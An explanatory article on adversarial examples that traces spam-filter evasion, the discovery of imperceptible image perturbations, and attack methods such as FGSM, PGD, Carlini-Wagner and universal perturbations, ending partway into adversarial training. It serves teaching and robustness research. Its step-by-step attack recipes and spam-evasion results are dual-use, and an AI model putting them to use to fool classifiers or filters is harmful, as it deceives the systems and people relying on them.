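# Adversarial examples and the later uses of imperceptible perturbations

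## How models read images, and where a small change can enter

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered by a small, computed amount so that the model gives a wrong answer, or a specific answer that person chose. The alteration is usually called a perturbation and written δ, so the model receives x + δ instead of the original input x. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after the addition of noise too faint for a person to notice.

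Researchers first reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and for years they treated it mostly as a security flaw. Others have since used the same computation for different purposes. People add perturbations to their portraits to interfere with face recognition, and to their artworks so that image generators copy the style badly. Data owners can perturb a whole dataset so that a model trained on it learns little. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts five separate research communities working on protective uses for images alone. Attackers can also use perturbed training data to corrupt a model.

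### Images, scores and loss

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a grayscale image, each pixel is one number from 0 for black to 255 for white, as Farias and Ramakrishnan explain in *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2024). A colour pixel takes three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image model receives a photograph of 800 by 600 pixels only as a list of 1.44 million numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a small and widely used research dataset, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each.

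A classifier turns the list of pixel values into one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) works through a toy case with three classes and a four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. For the class "dog", the classifier has four weights, 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and an offset of 3.2. Multiplying each pixel value by its weight, then adding the results and the offset, gives a dog score of 437.9. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with an offset of 1.1, which gives a score of −96.8. The score for "ship" is about 61, so the answer is dog. A neural network chains many layers of this kind of arithmetic, with a simple non-linear step between them, and may have millions of weights or more.

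A training program finds the weights from labelled examples, using the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the current scores are. The usual method first converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. In another example from Li and colleagues, the correct class has a score of 3.2 and two wrong ones have 5.1 and −1.7. The correct class gets a probability of 0.13, so the loss is 2.04. The loss would be zero if the correct class had a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if ten classes were equally probable.

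### One loss, two gradients

The gradient lists, for each number the loss depends on, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. The loss depends on both the weights and the pixels, so one can take the gradient with respect to either.

Training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this over many images. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label, training adjusts θ to make loss(θ, x, y) as small as possible. An attack holds θ fixed and adjusts δ, the change to the image, to make loss(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible within some limit on δ, such as allowing no pixel to change by more than a budget ε. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising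 the loss for the correct one.

The four-pixel classifier shows both gradients if the dog score stands in for the loss. Raising the first pixel by one raises the dog score by 1.5, the pixel's weight, while raising the first weight by one raises the score by 56, the pixel's value. An attacker who knows the weights therefore knows which way to push each pixel. Dog leads cat by 534.7 points, and comparing the two rows of weights shows that the most efficient way to cut that lead is to lower the first three pixels and raise the fourth. Changing all four by one unit cuts the lead by 7.1 points. That is a small fraction of the lead, but an ordinary photograph has over a million numbers that an attacker can change.

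The weights of a deep network don't readily show how each pixel affects the output, but a computer can calculate it. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards through the layers and can find the gradient for the pixels as easily as for the weights. Grosse and Ba's lecture *Optimizing the Input* lists adversarial inputs as one use of the pixel gradient, alongside more innocent ones such as visualising what a network has learned. In a University of Toronto exercise, students freeze the weights of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, and adjust a random image until the network labels it a Samoyed dog. Slides from the Interactive Audio Lab explain geometrically that training moves the boundary between classes, but one could instead keep the boundary fixed and move the data point.

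### Feature space

Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three altered copies, one partly covered, one tinted and one shifted by a single pixel. All three are equally far from the original by pixel distance, even though the shifted copy looks the same as the original and the covered one looks clearly different.

Neural networks compute an intermediate description of an image before classifying it. ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, reduces an image to 512 numbers before it scores 1,000 classes, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Those numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in the network's feature space, where images that the network treats as similar lie close together.

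Suppose a network used only two numbers, the first high for fur and the second high for wheels. A photograph of a dog might sit at (0.9, 0.1), and so might the same photograph shifted by a pixel. A truck might sit at (0.1, 0.9). If a perturbation leaves the dog looking like a dog but moves its point to (0.2, 0.8), any later step that relies on these two numbers will treat the picture as a truck. Gradient descent on the pixels can also find such a perturbation, with the distance to the truck's point as the loss. This requires no class label, so the method is useful against systems that do something other than classify. Real features are less neatly separated. Stevinson and colleagues describe networks that represent more concepts than they have numbers, as directions that partly overlap.

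A feature extractor is a network, or the front part of one, that people use only to produce this description. OpenAI's CLIP is among the best known. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output points in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each image moves closer to its own text and further from the other texts in the batch. CLIP can then classify an image without any training on those classes, by encoding the image and the class names and picking the nearest name. It equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million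 labelled training images. OpenAI published the weights, so anyone can compute CLIP's gradients.

### Text-to-image models and fine-tuning

A text-to-image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, the open model that most research on protecting artworks has focused on. An image encoder first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent. With a reduction factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. During training, the program mixes random noise into the latent, and a network learns to predict that noise by minimizing the squared error. The network also receives the caption through a text encoder, so it learns which pictures go with which words. To generate an image, the program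 starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, guided by the prompt. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Rombach and colleagues added the compression to save computation, reasoning that most of the bits in an image record detail people cannot perceive. But the encoder is itself a neural network with a gradient, and a faint, well-chosen perturbation can still change its output substantially.

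Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small new set of examples. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) did this with three to five pictures of a single subject, each with a caption such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters with little prior meaning for the model. About 1,000 training steps, or five minutes on one data-centre graphics processor of the time, taught the model to associate the string with that dog, so a prompt could then place the dog in a bucket or on the Acropolis. To keep the model from forgetting other dogs, they also trained it on dog pictures it had generated itself. (Textual Inversion, a lighter method from the same period, leaves the model unchanged and learns only a new word for it to use.) The same procedure can use photographs of a person to reproduce their likeness, or artworks to reproduce the artist's style. In *Glaze*,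 Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report that as few as 20 pieces were enough to copy a style, in about 18 minutes on an old consumer graphics card. A mimic may not need to fine-tune to copy a famous artist, because the original training data already paired the artist's name with their work.

### Evasion and poisoning

A perturbed image can reach a model during training or afterward, and the standard terms follow that division. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "evasion" for changes to the inputs of a trained model. Evasion leaves the model's weights unchanged and causes wrong answers only on the altered inputs. It does not always require gradients. The guide cites a study of 4,600 images that a commercial detector for phishing websites had marked as uncertain. Researchers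 found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

Poisoning happens earlier, when someone inserts or alters training data. Training fits the model's weights to this data, and the model may then misbehave on inputs that nobody has altered. In some versions the poisoner also controls the labels. In others, which the guide classes as "clean-label", the poisoner can change only the image. A person who posts a photograph on a public website is roughly in the clean-label position, since whoever collects the photograph decides how to label it and which model to train on it.

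An evasion attack works against a model whose weights already exist. A poisoning attack has to steer a later training run, and the attacker may not know its starting point, other data or settings. The same protective perturbation on a picture acts as evasion if a stranger edits the picture with a finished image generator, and as poisoning if the stranger fine-tunes the generator on it.

### Access to the model

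Computing a gradient requires the weights, so it matters who has them. With white-box access, a person knows the whole system, including its architecture and weights. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers make it to test a system against the worst case. With black-box access, a person knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Gray-box access falls in between, such as when a person knows the architecture but not the weights.

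Someone with black-box access can find a perturbation in two ways. The first is to query the model repeatedly. If the model returns scores, small trial changes to the input reveal roughly which way the gradient points. Some methods need only the final label, and recent ones typically take fewer than 1,000 queries. The second is to use a surrogate, a model the person can inspect because they downloaded it or trained it for the purpose. They compute the perturbation on the surrogate with ordinary gradients, then try it on the target. If it works there too, the perturbation is said to transfer.

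People protecting a picture usually have only black-box access. The owner of a portrait can rarely inspect the recognition service that will process it, and may not know which service that will be. Zhang and colleagues observe that a white-box test is therefore the easiest test for a protective perturbation, although it is the hardest for a defence against attacks. Artists have been somewhat better placed, because the large majority of mimics worked with Stable Diffusion, whose encoder anyone can download. Shan and colleagues therefore began by assuming that artist and mimic use the same feature extractor, and relaxed the assumption only later. But the mimic still has the advantage of acting second. The artist has to choose a perturbation before publishing and cannot revise the copies already in circulation, while the mimic can compress them, process them or wait for a different model.

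## The discovery of adversarial examples

Researchers were fooling trained spam filters with small, calculated changes almost ten years before anyone did it to a deep network. Many filters at the time used naive Bayes, which counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail. Each word of a new message raises or lowers its spam score by a fixed amount, much as each pixel affects the score of the four-pixel dog classifier. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch and add words that lower the score.

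### Spam filters

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he had presented at an MIT conference in 2004, both against the naive Bayes spam filter POPFile. The first added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. The second worked by using feedback from a web bug in each message, a remote image that, when loaded, showed him that the message had got through. Graham-Cumming trained another Bayesian system on the words in the successful messages, and after sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the filter. He considered this attack impractical, partly because users can block it by switching off remote images. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, agreed that it wasn't worth the effort against one person, but thought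 it might be against a large group sharing one filter configuration.

Wittel and Wu also tried to get spam past filters without using feedback from them. They created 1,000 random variations of a short spam message, each with 100 common English words added, and the filter SpamBayes classified 943 of them as legitimate. When the added words were drawn from a whole dictionary instead, SpamBayes classified none of the variations as legitimate. Another filter, CRM114, caught every variation in both tests.

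In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) used optimization instead of guesswork to find changes that would get spam past a naive Bayes filter. They assigned a cost to each change a spammer could make and looked for the lowest-cost set that would make the filter classify the message as legitimate. They called the result the "minimum cost camouflage". If the spammer can only add words and every word has the same cost, the solution is to add the words that lower the spam score most. In a collection with 481 spam messages, naive Bayes missed 94 when the messages were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. A filter that anticipated the added words missed 93, but Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the filter and spammer knew each other's costs and settings.

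*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. The spammer can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from a legitimate message that passes the filter and removes its differences from the spam one at a time, keeping each change only if the message still passes. It also looks for pairs of differences that it can replace with a single one. Lowd and Meek proved that, against a linear filter that only checks which words are present, the final message never differs from the spam by more than twice the smallest number of changes needed to pass.

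They tested the method on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of changed words was between 10 and 34, depending on the filter and the word list, and in over half the runs the number was within 17% of the minimum possible. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. These figures exclude runs that could not start because no permitted change affected the filter's classification (16% of runs for one type of filter and 28% for the other). Spammers already added words typical of legitimate mail so often that the technique had a name, the "good word attack". Lowd and Meek studied it separately in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*.

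### Following the gradient

All of these filters were linear or close to it. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the best word to add does not depend on the message. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be much harder to evade. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, quote a 2013 study in which the most aggressive strategy for evading a malicious-PDF detector worked for only 0.025% of the files. But that strategy suited linear classifiers, and the detector was nonlinear.

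Later in 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented an attack for nonlinear classifiers. The attack computes the gradient of the classifier's "malicious" score with respect to the input and takes small steps in the direction that lowers the score. Whenever the total change exceeds a set limit, the algorithm moves the input back to the limit. It continues after the label changes, because a defender could catch an input just past the boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold.

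Their main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counting about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might corrupt the file. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. A nonlinear version took somewhat more additions to fool. The attack was at first much less successful against neural networks, but only because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, which left no useful gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues solved this by adding a term to the attack that pulled the file towards known harmless files. They also repeated the attack with a surrogate classifier trained on just 100 files labelled by the target, and it succeeded only slightly less often.

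In the same paper, Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white, but did not require the change to be hard to see.

### The smallest change to an image

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues arrived at a similar calculation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, while studying what deep networks learn. Half of the paper is about feature space, where they found that images that strongly activated a random combination of a network's units had as much in common as images that activated a single unit. For the other half, they searched for the smallest changes to an image that would make a network misclassify it. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected obvious changes to the background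 or the objects, and were surprised that the changes were almost invisible. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and every pixel of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

Here f is the classifier, and ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 (Euclidean) norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps the result a valid image. This is Dalvi and colleagues' camouflage problem with pixels instead of words and a different measure of distance.

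Solving it exactly is hard for a deep network, because the condition on the label gives an optimizer no hint about which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimized a sum instead:

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with the pixels still between 0 and 1.

The loss term favours the wrong label l, while the other term penalizes large changes. A higher value of c keeps the image closer to the original but may not produce the label, so the procedure searches for a value that produces it with as little change as possible. For each value, it runs L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the function curves. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a deep network's loss is not convex, so there may be smaller perturbations than the ones the procedure finds. The method also needs many gradient computations per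 image, which the fast gradient sign method soon reduced to one.

Szegedy and colleagues chose "ostrich" as the wrong label for AlexNet. Their illustrations show randomly chosen images that AlexNet classified correctly before the perturbation and as ostriches after it. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The differences are so faint that the paper's figures show them magnified tenfold. The researchers found adversarial perturbations for every image they tried, on every network they studied, including one with about a billion weights trained on unlabelled YouTube images.

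### Computed and random changes

Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, to test whether random noise would disrupt the networks as much as computed perturbations did. They measured distortion as the square root of the average squared pixel change, which is comparable to the standard deviation of random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth of that size, reduced its accuracy to 0%. The 0% is partly a result of the method, because the search continues until the label changes, but it was surprising that such small perturbations were enough.

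The digit results also show that a model did not have to be deep to have adversarial examples. Fooling a plain linear classifier took an average distortion of 0.062, and fooling a network with two hidden layers took 0.058. Penalizing large weights made the linear classifier harder to fool but less accurate. With the strongest penalty, the required distortion rose to 0.14 and the error on ordinary test images rose from 7.4% to 20%.

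### How well the first examples transferred

Szegedy and colleagues next tested the images they had perturbed for one model on other models. Among models trained on the same digits, the results varied widely. Images perturbed for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused an error rate of 20.3% in a network with two hidden layers of 100, while images perturbed for the smaller network caused an error rate of 6.6% in the larger one. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than either perturbation, caused no errors in either network. Some of the other error rates overstate the effect of the perturbations. The linear classifier with the strongest weight penalty misclassified 21.1% of the images perturbed for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

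"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports a stricter test, in which the 60,000 training images were split into two halves. Networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, were trained on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, was trained on the other. Test images were then perturbed for each network, first at the minimal size of about 0.06 and then with the perturbation enlarged to 0.1. The table gives each network's error rates on the images made for the other networks.

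| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | Training data | Errors at minimal size | Errors at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B and C | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

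The original evidence that minimal perturbations transfer between networks was therefore modest. All three networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images, so the perturbations added only three to six errors per hundred images between networks trained on different halves of the data. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a "relatively large fraction" of the examples carried over to networks trained on different data, which fits the enlarged perturbations much better than the minimal ones. They acknowledged that the effect weakens considerably. The networks were also small digit classifiers, and the paper has no transfer figures for AlexNet.

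Biggio and colleagues' point about thresholds helps explain the weak transfer at minimal size. A minimal perturbation moves an image just across the first network's boundary, so a second network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify it correctly. Enlarging the perturbation by about two thirds moves the image further in the same direction, and many more of the images then cross the second boundary too. Even partial transfer to a network that shares no training images with the original is evidence that the perturbations are not accidents of one training run. Later methods produce perturbations that transfer much better.

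Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. This lowered a small network's error on ordinary digits to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a weight penalty alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They saw an improvement only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the hidden layers. They did not report whether the network had become harder to fool.

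### The broken assumption

Researchers had argued that depth helps a network generalize to inputs far from its training examples, such as a familiar object seen from a new angle. They took for granted that the network would do well on inputs very close to those examples. Szegedy and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly: within some small radius of each training image, the model gives a high probability to the correct label. The assumption is reasonable for pictures, since a change too small to see does not normally turn one object into another. It also underlies many kernel methods, which make predictions from a new input's similarity to the training examples. The adversarial examples showed that deep networks violate the assumption under changes too small for people to see.

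It was puzzling that a network could do well on new test images yet have errors right next to almost all of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare yet dense, like the rational numbers. There is a rational number arbitrarily close to any point on the number line, but a number drawn at random from the line has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, a test set might almost never contain an adversarial example even though an optimizer can find one near every test image. The noise experiment is consistent with this explanation, since random changes of the same size rarely cause errors. But it does not measure how common adversarial examples are, and Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had no deep understanding of this.

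They also examined AlexNet's stability by computing, for each layer, an upper bound on how much it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a fully connected layer, the bound is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The bounds for AlexNet's eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the normalization steps between some layers, so in principle a tiny change in the pixels could cause a huge change in the output.

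Large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist. The direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer hardly stretches, making the true effect far smaller than the product of the layers' bounds. Small bounds would guarantee that no small perturbation can change the answer, so Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalizing large bounds during training. They also noted that the bounds do not explain why adversarial examples transfer.

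The bounds rule out a literal reading of "dense". If the total stretch is finite and the correct class is ahead by some margin, a small enough change to the image cannot alter the classification. Each correctly classified image is therefore surrounded by a region with no adversarial examples, and the experiments show only that this region is too small to be useful.

### Who was first

Many papers date the field to Szegedy and colleagues, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. They trace it to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and note that it had its own workshop by 2007. They describe the two gradient attacks of 2013 as a "parallel discovery" and argue that deep-learning researchers later reinvented other known techniques, including the use of surrogates. Biggio and Roli have a stake in the question because both co-wrote the earlier 2013 paper, but earlier publications support them on method.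 By the end of 2005, spam researchers had published both the search for the nearest input that a classifier gets wrong and a way to approximate it through queries alone. The PDF experiments added gradients, nonlinear targets and a surrogate.

*Wild Patterns* overstates the 2013 paper's results on images. It presents the altered handwritten digits as the first adversarial examples against nonlinear algorithms on that dataset, but the 2013 paper states that the target was a linear support vector machine. The paper's nonlinear results all come from PDF files. Someone who opens a doctored spam message can see the extra words. It was Szegedy and colleagues who showed that leading image classifiers fail on changes people can barely see, and that some of these changes also work on networks with a different design and different training data.

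Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces an error, while Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident error within a fixed limit on the change. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change is a good measure of a model's sensitivity but a poor test of its security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. They recommend finding the strongest attack within a set limit on the perturbation, then raising the limit step by step to see how quickly accuracy falls.

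## Computing a perturbation, and training models to resist it

Most attacks since 2013 have solved either Biggio and colleagues' problem, the worst error within a budget, or Szegedy and colleagues' problem, the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write both as measures of how robust a model is. For one image x with correct label y, the two problems are

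maximize loss(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

For a chosen wrong label t, the condition in the second problem becomes f(x + δ) = t.

Solving either problem exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, so an attack gives only an estimate. An attack that finds an adversarial example within the budget shows that the model is vulnerable on that image, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound, which later attacks can lower.

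The budget also depends on the norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three in common use: the L2 norm; the L0 norm, which counts the pixels that change; and the max norm, written ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single value. The most common budget in research is a max norm of 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. None of the three norms measures exactly what people notice.

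### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search of the year before with a formula that needs one gradient. They treated the loss near the original image as if it were linear:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i, and δᵢ is the change to that value. Under the max norm, each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximize each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that limit when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gradient and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore

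δ = ε · sign(gradient)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method. If the gradients have an average size of m, the increase is εmn, which grows with the number of pixel values n even though no value changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum.

The formula does not depend on the size of each gradient, so a pixel with hardly any influence changes as much as the most influential one. This is because the max norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so changing more pixels by the same amount does not increase it. Under an L2 budget, the same linear argument gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes the influential pixels most.

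In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. With a perturbation of ε = 0.007 added, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

For a truly linear classifier, the method finds the worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same budget, a deeper network trained on all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4% and an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A quarter of the full range is a noticeable change, but Goodfellow and colleagues considered it fair for these digits because nearly every pixel is either black or white, and people can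 still read the results easily.

The method is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer from a deep network. Carlini and Wagner tested it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with target labels chosen at random. Even when they searched for the best value of ε for each image, the method produced the target label only 2% of the time. A version that took many small steps succeeded 99% of the time.

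### Many small steps

The linear approximation is good only close to the image where the attacker computed the gradient. Recomputing the gradient after each small step avoids most of the problem. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It works as follows under the max norm:

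1. Change every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, to get a starting point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any value more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and any value outside the valid range goes back to the end of the range.
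5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If there is time, start again from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the projection. (The attack climbs the loss, so the word "descent" fits only if one thinks of it as lowering the negative of the loss.) Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF classifiers already had this structure of gradient steps and a return to the limit. Under an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε instead of clipping each value.

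A toy example with three pixels shows what the repetition adds. Suppose a model gives the wrong label whenever the following score is positive:

s = (x₁ − 103)(x₂ − 60) + 4x₃ − 1,040

The product makes the score nonlinear, because the effect of each of the first two pixels depends on the value of the other. The gradient of s is (x₂ − 60, x₁ − 103, 4). The original image is (100, 70, 252), the budget ε is 8, and the step α is 5. The attack starts from the original image instead of a random point to keep the arithmetic short.

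| | Pixels | Gradient there | After the step, before projection | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (100, 70, 252), score −62 | (10, −3, 4) | (105, 65, 257) | (105, 65, 255) | −10 |
| Step 2 | (105, 65, 255), score −10 | (5, 2, 4) | (110, 70, 260) | (108, 70, 255) | +30 |

In step 1, the projection lowers the third pixel to 255, the highest value a pixel can have. In step 2, it also lowers the first pixel from 110 to 108, which is 8 above the original. The gradient for the second pixel is negative at first but becomes positive once the first pixel rises above 103, so the attack reverses its earlier change to the second pixel. The final perturbation is (8, 0, 3), and the model now gives the wrong label.

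The fast gradient sign method, which uses the whole budget in one step, would have moved the second pixel down by 8 and stopped at (108, 62, 255). The score there is −10, so the label would still be correct. Two more steps of projected gradient descent would reach (108, 78, 255), where the score is 70, the highest possible within the budget.

The loss of a real network has many local maxima, and gradient steps could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at very different perturbations, often nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also acknowledged that their experiments might have missed a few isolated points with a much higher loss.

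### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner returned to the other problem, finding the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimized a weighted sum:

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

In their notation, f is no longer the classifier but a function that is zero or less exactly when the model answers t. They tried seven such functions, and the best and worst differed by a factor of three in the size of the resulting perturbations. The usual training loss was the worst. Their preferred choice uses the raw class scores, before the model converts them to probabilities:

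f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ)

When κ is 0, once t has the highest score, raising it further does not improve the search objective. A higher κ makes the search continue until t's score leads by κ, which produces a larger perturbation but makes the model more confident in its error.

Raw scores work better than probabilities because, near the original image, the model gives t a probability of almost zero, and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it. Carlini and Wagner measured a gradient of about one millionth there, compared with about one half near the adversarial example. With probabilities, the weight c has to be enormous for the search to move at all, and it then outweighs the term that keeps the perturbation small. The raw score of t rises almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial example, so a single value of c can suit the whole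 search.

The procedure uses 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest c that still gives the target label, with up to 10,000 gradient steps per round. It writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimizes w, so pixels stay valid without clipping. Image files store only whole numbers, and rounding can undo such small perturbations, so the program sometimes has to adjust individual pixels afterwards.

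On ordinary models, the attack produced the target label for every image. Its L0 and L2 perturbations were between a half and a tenth the size of the best earlier ones. Carlini and Wagner write that, on ImageNet, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to get any label they wanted. Their own averages are slightly higher than this suggests. Under the max norm, they needed about one step of 255 to cause any error, one and a half for a random target, and two and a half for the model's least likely label. The attack was often 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but never took more than a few minutes per image.

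### One perturbation for many images

All these methods compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that looks for a single δ that changes a network's answer on most images. The algorithm goes through a set of images, adding the current δ to each. If the network's answer stays the same, it finds the smallest extra change that alters the answer, adds this to δ and projects the sum back into the budget. It repeats this process until δ works on enough of the images. With 10,000 training images and a max norm of 10 out of 255, perturbations computed separately for six networks changed each network's answers on 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images. For GoogLeNet, even 500 training images, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, gave a δ that worked on more than 30% of new images. A perturbation computed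 on the network VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of the answers of each of the other five. Someone who has such a perturbation can add it to a new picture without access to any model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also retrained one network on perturbed images, but a newly computed universal perturbation still changed 76% of its answers, down from 94%.

### Adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method was fast enough to generate perturbations during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with equal weight on its losses for ordinary and perturbed digits, generating new perturbations as the model's weights changed. Its error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on perturbed digits, and fell slightly on ordinary ones. But they tested it mainly with the same one-step method they used in training.

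Mądry and colleagues showed why that test is too easy. Networks they trained on one-step perturbations with a large budget learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that the method produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent and did badly on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues also pointed to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so the true accuracy could not have been much above chance.

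They described the goal as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

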